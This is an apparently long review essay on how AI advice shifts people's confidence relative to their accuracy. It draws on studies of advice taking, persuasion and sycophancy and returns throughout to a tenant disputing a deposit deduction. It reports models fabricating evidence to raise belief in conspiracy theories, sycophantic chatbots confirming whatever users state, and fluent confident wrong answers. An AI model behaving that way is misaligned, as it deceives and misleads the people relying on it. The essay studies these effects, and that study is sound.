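A tenant who says she is 90% sure might mean that she trusts the chatbot, or that she now trusts her own judgment about deposits. These two kinds of confidence can differ, and Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured both in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Their participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Before and after writing each plan, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information from 1 to 7.

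In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. Those who asked gained more confidence in the AI, while those who declined gained more confidence in themselves. But those who declined were already surer of their own planning, so this difference may not have come from the advice. In the second study, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, so differences between the groups could be attributed to the advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

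Whether they deserved it depends on what counts as a good plan. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each piece of AI advice. In the first study, that step appeared in 15% of plans by people who saw the advice and 30% of plans by people who declined it. Yet the plans written with advice covered 55% of the points in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others. Similarly, a tenant who uses a chatbot to help write to her landlord might make twice as many good points but be less likely to think of the inventory from the day she moved in, because the chatbot's list looked complete.

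These comparisons come from the study in which people chose whether to take advice, so they don't prove that the advice made anyone forget a step. GPT-4 also scored the plans. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the AI made people worse at judging their own performance, because among those who took advice, more self-confident people wrote slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined it, more self-confident people wrote more complete plans, but that link could have been due to chance, so the difference between the groups is weak evidence.

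People can do better with AI and still overestimate how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

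Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. That pattern weakened or disappeared when people used the AI. Koch suggests that people judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce, and that AI makes everyone's work look competent.

### Advice that adds confidence without adding accuracy

People might become surer after reading advice simply because it contains good information. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of advice to separate the effect of the information from that of its presentation. Ninety-eight people judged 40 claims as true or false and said whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. They could then ask for advice and revise both answers. One style stated the decisive fact from Wikipedia. Others explained it step by step, left out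 the key detail, were meant to mislead, or consisted only of a question. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sports company ASICS, the question was how Nike and ASICS are connected.

Overall accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Average confidence rose under all eight styles, but accuracy clearly improved under only five. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. The style that only asked questions, without giving an answer, raised average confidence but produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

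The experiment had no group that simply thought again without advice, so a second look may account for some of the added confidence. The accuracy figures also need care, because each style of advice covered only five claims and 26 of the 40 claims were false. With that imbalance, any advice that made readers more suspicious would have raised their scores, even if they got no better at telling true claims from false ones. This could explain why even the advice meant to mislead people seemed to help them a little, which Sabouri and colleagues first suspected was because spotting a trick makes readers more careful. The rise in confidence is the safer result because it doesn't depend on the balance of true and false claims in the same way.

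Participants' favourite style surrounded the relevant fact with distracting context, but it did not clearly improve accuracy. They ranked the plain statement of the decisive fact in the middle, although it was among the most helpful styles.

People can also adopt an adviser's confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward an AI's expressed confidence. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced but did not eliminate it.

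People may perceive confidence in an AI even when it expresses none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people watched another agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed. In the basic task, the agent picked which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The screen described the agent as either another participant or a robot, but the same procedure generated its speed and errors in both cases. Observers rated the robot as more confident.

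The observers did the same when the agent was a "computer algorithm" and when it answered general knowledge questions, but the difference shrank when it judged emotions. The difference also depended on how accurate people believed the agent to be. None of these agents was a chatbot, and the observers were rating someone else's confidence rather than their own. Still, the result suggests that the tenant might think a chatbot is more certain than a friend when both say "the deduction is unlawful".

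Chatbots that always sounded unsure could lead people to dismiss correct answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that people rejected even accurate AI recommendations when these came with low confidence, and rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high. A tenant with a good case, for example, could lose her deposit by ignoring a correct but hesitant answer.

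### What a more accurate AI would change

The obvious objection to this research is that the researchers rigged the questions by choosing film trivia that the model nearly always got wrong. Nobody has to use a model that way in ordinary life, where chatbots are often right. People know this, so it is sensible for them to rely on chatbots without checking every answer. The researchers didn't warn participants that the AI was unreliable on these questions or tell them afterwards which answers were wrong. People who trust a usually accurate source and happen to ask it questions it gets wrong are unlucky rather than careless.

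Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, because with a reliable AI they couldn't have told a loss of judgment from sensible delegation. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. The objection is right about the size of the harm, because a 66-point gap between confidence and accuracy when the AI is almost always wrong can't predict the gap in everyday use.

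Shaw and Nave's first experiment makes it possible to estimate how the gap would change with a better AI. People were right 31.5% of the time when the AI was wrong and 71.0% when it was right. If the AI is right on a share q of the questions, then:

expected accuracy = 31.5% + q × 39.5%

If the AI's accuracy changed but people still consulted it, followed it and felt sure just as they did in the experiment, their confidence would stay at 77.0%.

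| AI right on | Expected accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no AI) | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| 0% of questions | 31.5% | 77.0% | 45.5 points |
| 50% | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
| 66% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 19.4 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | 77.0% | 9.9 points |
| 100% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.0 points |

On these assumptions, an AI that is right more than about 36% of the time makes people more accurate than they would be alone, and one that is right more than about 66% of the time also makes them less overconfident. If confidence falls by a point for each wrong answer, the second threshold rises to about 70%. These are estimates from one set of seven puzzles, and people might well rely more on an AI that had proved accurate. But they show that the same rise in confidence can be too large for the accuracy gained with one AI and too small for that gained with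 another.

A July 2026 test of newer models by Marcoccia and colleagues supports the same point. They gave their six film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the paper's list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five right, or 83%, while people without AI got about 28%. Anyone who had copied either model's answers with 76% confidence would have been slightly underconfident. They would also have done better to copy the answers than to say "I don't know", even with money at stake. The 83% is a rough figure because the paper records only one reply per model to each question. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

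The experiments therefore don't establish that using AI makes people less accurate overall. When the AI or the advice was reasonably good, people mostly did better with it on the logic problems, the true-or-false claims and most of the points scored in the event plans. None of the experiments drew its questions from what people ask chatbots, so they don't show how large the average gain or loss is in daily life.

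Better models don't make people's confidence a better guide to whether a particular answer is correct. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. If the same is true of an AI that is right 90% of the time, its users will be as confident in the 10% of answers that are wrong as in the rest.

One of the film questions shows how this could happen. Monica, a character in an Italian comedy, drives a Toyota Aygo, but all three newer models got her vehicle wrong. GPT-5.5 answered that she drives a scooter and mentioned her pizza deliveries, Gemini answered that she had no car and described her ex-husband's Fiat, and Claude answered a Toyota Auris, citing an online database of cars in films. These replies were about as detailed as the correct ones, so someone who had just received five good answers from GPT-5.5 would have had little reason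 to doubt its answer about the scooter.

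## Whether people are convinced more by true arguments than by false ones

GPT-5.5's wrong answer about the scooter was about as detailed as its correct ones, but people might still notice that the case for a wrong answer is weaker. The truth advantage is the extent to which arguments for true claims persuade more than arguments for false ones. If it is large, the tenant can treat being convinced as evidence that the deduction is unlawful, because she would probably have stayed doubtful if the chatbot had been wrong. If there is no truth advantage, she would have been just as likely to be convinced whether or not the chatbot was right, so being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.

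### Why truth might persuade better

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental abilities for judging what others tell them. Their argument is evolutionary. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore what others said. People still depend on one another's words, so they must be fairly good at rejecting bad information. Mercier developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think.

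According to *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026), vigilance involves weighing the source and comparing the claim with what one already believes. People make this comparison even when they aren't trying to. In reading experiments, they slowed down at statements that contradicted their knowledge, although their task required them to ignore the contradiction. If the chatbot tells the tenant that landlords may never charge for paint, and she remembers a friend who had to pay for a wall covered in crayon, she will notice the conflict and can ask about it.

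AI could make this kind of vigilance more useful. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and a chatbot can find and explain that evidence in seconds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including theories about vaccines and the moon landings. Their later work suggested that the facts the AI supplied were what changed people's minds. On the hopeful view, these people were open to evidence and changed their minds once they heard good arguments against their particular reasons for belief.

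Kubsch doubts that vigilance protects people against a chatbot's errors as well as it does against a human speaker's. Listeners can notice a speaker's hesitation or lack of expertise, but a chatbot's fluent prose leaves readers little besides their own knowledge of the subject to judge it by.

To find out whether truth makes arguments more persuasive, researchers need to have the same AI argue for false claims too.

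### One AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared the two in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. Those who gave ratings between 25 and 75 out of 100 were randomly assigned to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. In every study except the third, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three studies rated 91% of them false and only 2% true, so the AI that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

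| Study and model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

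In the first two studies, the AI moved people about as far toward the theories as away from them, and the small differences could be due to chance. One participant in Study 2 began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence for the theory.

True arguments produced more very large changes of mind, a difference that the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it, so a change this large was about 2.3 times as likely when the AI argued for the truth. The false arguments made many people slightly more inclined to believe the theory, while the true ones led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. The later studies also found more large changes when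 the AI argued for the truth. This gives some support to the hopeful view, though the tenant's gain of 30 points is smaller than the changes Costello and colleagues singled out.

People's opinions of the AI were a poor indicator of its honesty. In Study 1, participants rated the strength of the misleading AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theories. They also said the misleading AI gave them more new information, and they found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose more after talking to it. Study 2 found similar differences in the ratings. However, one analysis of all four studies together contradicts the paper's abstract and the detailed results of the first two studies by showing better ratings for the debunking AI.

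One likely reason for the higher ratings is that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued for the theory was supporting their suspicion rather than challenging it. The tenant also starts with a suspicion, and she may find a chatbot that confirms it more informative than one that corrects her.

After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone in the misled groups that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims. In Study 1, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. In Study 4, people the AI had talked out of a theory also had a corrective conversation, but they mostly kept their new view. This suggests that corrections don't simply reverse whatever people heard last.

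The new false beliefs were easy to correct, but the participants received the correction within minutes from researchers who knew the AI had misled them. The tenant would receive a correction only if she or someone else already doubted the chatbot's answer.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In Study 4 they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear sharing something false would damage their reputation. The same caution might lead the tenant to check a claim before she puts it in a letter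 to her landlord, even if she already believes it.

### Telling the AI to use only accurate claims

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues repeated Study 2 but told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for the theories, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

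Part of the change came from the model not following its other instruction. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in that 15% of conversations. When the model did promote the theory, the effect was still about 64% as large as in Study 2.

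True statements can also mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points in the first two studies and 5 points in the third. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them. A chatbot could truthfully tell the tenant that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear, that her paint was eight years old and that tribunals have sided with tenants in similar cases. If it left out that the invoice also covers the scratches by the door, she could check every sentence, find each one correct and still reach a false conclusion about the whole deduction.

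Even without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people in Study 4. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and declined in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear arguments for it. In that condition, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

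True claims had a clear advantage over false ones with GPT-5.2 and the instructed GPT-4o, mainly because of which claims the models would argue for. Participants hadn't become better at judging arguments. Whether the tenant's conviction is evidence that she is right may therefore depend more on which chatbot she uses than on how critically she reads.

### Many claims, accurate or not

If people can't check facts during a conversation, many plausible claims may persuade them regardless of how many are true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion, talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 supporting claims, using AI tools they had tested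 against professional fact-checkers. They couldn't compare true conclusions with false ones because political opinions have no established correct answers.

The models received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to give facts and evidence. The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions tested. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

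People responded to information more than to stories or moral appeals, which fits the hopeful view that true arguments are more convincing. But the more information the models gave, the less accurate it tended to be. When told to rely on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

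These results don't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the versions they tested, the number of inaccurate claims also made no detectable difference to persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model that tries to make many claims runs out of well-supported ones. One kind of extra training made models more accurate without changing how persuasive they were, so developers don't always have to choose between the two.

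In a later set of experiments, listeners hardly noticed which claims were wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

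After the conversations, participants said whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

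The experiment can't show why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which is the mistake Kant warned against. In the first two cases, a long list could still give someone better reasons if its claims were true. But if the tenant has checked only one of a reply's twelve points, the number of points shouldn't reassure her.

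### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The chat partner argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and for a wrong answer on the rest.

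People gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. People who worked alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time, so this gap overstates the advantage of true arguments. Compared with people who worked alone, Claude's arguments raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one.

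Even these changes are hard to compare, because misleading arguments had more answers they could change. About 70% of the answers would have been right without Claude and could only get worse, while the other 30% could improve. If we assume that nobody moved away from the answer Claude recommended, its truthful arguments corrected about two in five of the answers that would have been wrong, and its misleading arguments spoiled about one in five of those that would have been right. By this rough measure, truthful arguments did have an advantage, likely because many of the people who would have been right already knew something about the answer and could use it to resist a misleading argument.

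### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated what people know about a question from what they know about their adviser. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The questions were so hard that participants in the first two experiments got only 49% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answers.

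The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some groups, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched.

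The researchers treated 0% confidence as a pure guess between the two answers, which is 50% on the scale used here. Their 20% therefore corresponds to 60%, and their 90% to 95%. The table shows starting confidence after this conversion, assuming participants read the original scale as the researchers did.

| Experiment and adviser | Starting confidence | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
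|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | about 60% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | about 60% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | about 98% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | about 98% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | about 98% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | about 98% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | about 95% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | about 95% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

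Without feedback, an AI that had just been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the always-wrong AI much less, although in Experiment 1, 61% still switched to its answer after seeing that it had been wrong four times.

The last question in Experiment 1 closely resembles the tenant's situation. Participants' average confidence in their answer rose from about 60% before the conversation to about 88% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 47%. The AI argued for the right answer only about half the time, so there was no reason to expect accuracy to rise much. But most participants became confident when they could have stayed unsure.

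In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, before they had seen any of its track record. A good record raised that figure only slightly, while a mixed record lowered it. People seem to trust an AI at first and lose trust when they learn about its mistakes, so someone who never learns about them has no reason to become more careful.

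### When truth did have an advantage

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage in conversations where the adviser's record couldn't explain the result. These were participants' first conversations and, in the three experiments where the adviser's final answer was equally likely to be true or false, their last ones. The last column of the table gives the share of convinced people who would be right if an adviser argued for the truth half the time.

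| Conversations | Convinced of a true answer | Convinced of a false answer | Convinced people who would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversation | 82% | 60% | 58% |
| AI, last conversation | 81% | 78% | 51% |
| AI, last conversation in Experiment 4 only | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Another person, last conversation in Experiment 4 | 65% | 33% | 66% |

The difference between the first and last conversations comes mostly from how sure people were beforehand. The first was always about a question they felt sure of, while in Experiments 1 and 2 the last was about one they felt least sure of. Jones and colleagues estimate that when people started out 75% confident, on the scale used here, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them of a true answer than of a false one, compared with about 17 points when they started at 95%. The tenant started below both levels,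 at 60%.

True arguments had an advantage over false ones mainly because of people who were confident and right. As the starting confidence of people with the right answer rose from 75% to 95%, the estimated chance that the AI would talk them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For people with the wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the chance only from 83% to 77%. Of the answers people felt most sure of, 45% were wrong, so confidence alone wasn't enough. People who were right were more likely to have real knowledge to set against a false argument.

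The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. In one version of Experiment 3, the AI gave only a hint naming one answer as correct, without reasons. In the early rounds without feedback, people who disagreed with a hint switched 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. In full conversations, they switched 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. The false answers were apparently no less believable when stated without reasons, but some were hard to defend.

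One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. The AI had to argue for day 5, and it admitted the mistake in 54% of those conversations. Across all the experiments, the AI abandoned 8% of the false positions it had to defend and only one of 1,467 true ones. Leaving out the conversations in which it abandoned its position made the overall truth advantage smaller and statistically uncertain, but the link with starting confidence remained. The tenant may get a similar benefit from asking follow-up questions if simple reasoning can test the answer, but she can't work out the wording of a deposit rule that way.

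Conversations can also mislead people. In the last round of Experiment 3, where the AI always argued for a false answer, it convinced 42% of people by talking with them and only 17% by giving a hint alone. Discussion can expose a false answer, but it also gives the AI a chance to explain away people's doubts.

Human advisers were less persuasive than the AI, but being persuaded by one was better evidence that the answer was true. In the last round, they convinced people of true answers about twice as often as false ones. They did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves. Perhaps they found it awkward to argue for something they thought was wrong, or couldn't think of good reasons for it. The AI's advantage for true answers was much smaller and could be due to chance in that experiment, as could the difference between human and AI advisers.

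The AI's small advantage when arguing for true answers may come from arguing for answers it would have given anyway. The model could answer most of these questions correctly, so when it argued for a false answer it was usually arguing against its own. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that, in debates between AI models judged by another model, the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. If this explains the result, a chatbot would defend its wrong answers as well as its right ones whenever it is mistaken, for example about the tenant's city rules.

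### Knowing little and never finding out

Real chatbots don't argue for the truth only half the time, and the main reason to believe one is how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot is right about 85% of deposit questions, and it persuades people 81% of the time when its answer is true and 78% of the time when its answer is false, as the AI did in its last conversations. Someone who knew its record could be 85% sure of its answer before reading any of its arguments. If she then found the arguments convincing, she could be about 85.5% sure, which is barely more.

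People learn that record through feedback. They don't need to understand the subject, since anyone can see that an adviser has been wrong four times out of four. But Jones and colleagues point out that in ordinary life feedback may come late, be hard to interpret or never come at all. A tribunal might rule on the tenant's deposit months after her chat, and it might base its decision on a missing inventory rather than on anything the chatbot said.

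People in these experiments mostly didn't make up for the lack of feedback by noticing the AI's errors themselves. In the early rounds of Experiment 2, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right, so they rejected some of the false arguments. At the end, people with the always-wrong AI also said it had been wrong more often than people with the always-right AI did, yet they followed it just as readily on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

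Quiz takers who were paid for correct answers seemed to become warier of Claude after resisting its arguments for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer during such an argument had followed Claude 73% of the time before it and 61% of the time afterwards. People who resisted a human persuader in the same way showed no such drop. The quiz takers had money at stake and knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and either could have made them more suspicious. But they could learn to be wary only from questions on which they already felt sure of the answer.

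Having some knowledge also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not harder to persuade, even though they had answered more questions correctly. Kubsch similarly argues that readers need some knowledge to check an answer against, and that once they have it, what matters is whether they are inclined to use it.

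Kubsch adds that a reader who trusts a claim because nothing she knows counts against it has judged well, even if the claim turns out to be false. That seems a fair defence against the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't justify a large gain in confidence. If the tenant knows so little about deposit law that hardly any answer could conflict with what she knows, she would have noticed nothing wrong with a false answer either.

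The tenant knows much more about her walls than about the law. If the chatbot assumes that the marks by the door are faded paint, she can remember scraping the wall with a bookcase and correct it. If the chatbot misquotes the rule on ordinary wear, she will probably find the misquotation as convincing as the real text.

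## Whether an agreeable AI misleads even a careful reasoner

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which answer the AI argued for. A sycophantic chatbot instead argues for whatever the user seems to believe. If the tenant writes that she thinks the deduction from her deposit is unlawful, it gives her reasons why she is right, and it does the same for her landlord when he describes his side.

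People sometimes come away from conversations with an agreeable chatbot sure of something false. They may be gullible: they like agreement and don't examine it. Or the chatbot may select what it tells them to fit what they already think, in which case even someone who weighs each reply correctly can go wrong. More careful thinking should solve the first problem, but it may not help with the second unless people also know how the chatbot selects its replies.

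### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths expressed the selection explanation mathematically. Their reasoner considers several hypotheses and has confidence p(h) in each. She tells the chatbot one of them as her guess, choosing each in proportion to her confidence in it. The chatbot then gives her an example, d.

Suppose a careful reasoner tells a chatbot her guess. An impartial chatbot would ignore the guess and give her an example drawn from the world, and after enough examples she would settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best. An agreeable chatbot gives her the kind of example she would expect to see if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she applies Bayes' rule as if the example came from the world.

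Before the reply, she thinks that example d has an overall probability of p(d), which is p(d | h) × p(h) added up over all the hypotheses. The probability that the agreeable chatbot actually gives her d is p(d | g) × p(g) added up over all the guesses g she might state. These are the same sum, so p(d) cancels when we average her new confidence over all possible examples:

average new confidence in h = Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h) × Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

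On average, she ends up exactly where she started. The truth appears nowhere in the calculation, so it can't pull her toward itself.

Suppose many tenants are each 60% confident that a deduction is unlawful, and 60% of them write "I think it's unlawful" while the other 40% write "I think it's lawful". Each reply makes one point. An impartial chatbot would make a point for "unlawful" 60% of the time if the deduction is unlawful and 40% of the time if it is lawful, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The agreeable chatbot instead chooses its point as if the tenant's stated view were true, so 52% of tenants (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) get a point for "unlawful" and rise to 69% confidence. The other 48% get a point for "lawful" and fall to 50%, which leaves the average at 60%. If the deduction were lawful, an impartial chatbot would have given only 40% of tenants a point for "unlawful", and the average would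 have fallen to 58%, slightly closer to the truth.

Over many rounds, however, each tenant becomes nearly certain of one view or the other. Since the average must stay at 60%, 60% of tenants end up sure that the deduction is unlawful and 40% that it is lawful, whatever the law is. Each has a long list of points supporting their view.

The proof assumes that people state each view with a probability equal to their confidence in it. But someone who is 60% sure of a view will probably state that view every time. If all the tenants did that, their average confidence would rise to about 62% after one reply even if the deduction were lawful, so the proof describes a fairly mild case.

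### A game about numbers

To see whether this happens to real people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test it with sequences that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. Every test succeeds because these sequences also fit the real, broader rule.

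In the new version, 557 people played three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence of three numbers, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. The groups differed in the instructions the AI received.

| Instruction to the AI | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
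|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the player and agree | 11.8% | – |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None beyond running the game | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who played with the default chatbot became more confident, although only 6% found the rule. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of people whose AI was told to confirm every guess. People who were shown random sequences soon saw one that contradicted their guess, and five times as many of them found the rule as in the default chatbot group. Their confidence fell steeply, which was mostly justified because seven in ten still had the wrong answer.

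Praise doesn't seem to have hidden the rule. The AI that flattered players had no instructions about which sequences to show, and its players did at least as well as those with the default chatbot. The default chatbot may not have been flattering players at all. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, and so look for examples that confirm it.

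The benefit of contradiction is less certain than the benefit of random examples. Players whose AI contradicted them found the rule more often than players whose AI confirmed their guesses, but that difference could be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final rating compared with 2% in the confirming group, though this can't explain a fivefold difference between the two groups. A more important limit is that the rule was broader than most people's guesses, which is when confirming examples are least informative. The game also took only about five minutes, and players had no personal stake in what the rule was.

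### A hundred rounds with an agreeable chatbot

Chandra and colleagues studied longer conversations by simulating them. Their user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the tenant's case, suppose that the deduction is actually lawful. Each round has four steps:

1. The tenant states a view. If she is 60% sure that the deduction is unlawful, she states that view with a probability of 60%.
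2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the view she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
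4. The tenant updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that the report was impartial.

The chatbot in this model only agrees with whatever the user said last and doesn't promote any particular belief. Any lasting false belief comes from the feedback loop between the user's statements and the chatbot's replies.

Each report seems to her to have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which is weak evidence. But weak evidence adds up quickly. Starting from 50%, or odds of 1, twelve more reports for a claim than against it bring the odds to

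1.5¹² ≈ 130

which is a confidence of 99.2%. Eleven would leave her just short of 99%. Only the difference counts, because a report on one side cancels a report on the other. The tenant, who starts at 60%, already has odds of 1.5 and needs only five net reports to reach 92%, even if the chatbot would have backed her whatever the law was.

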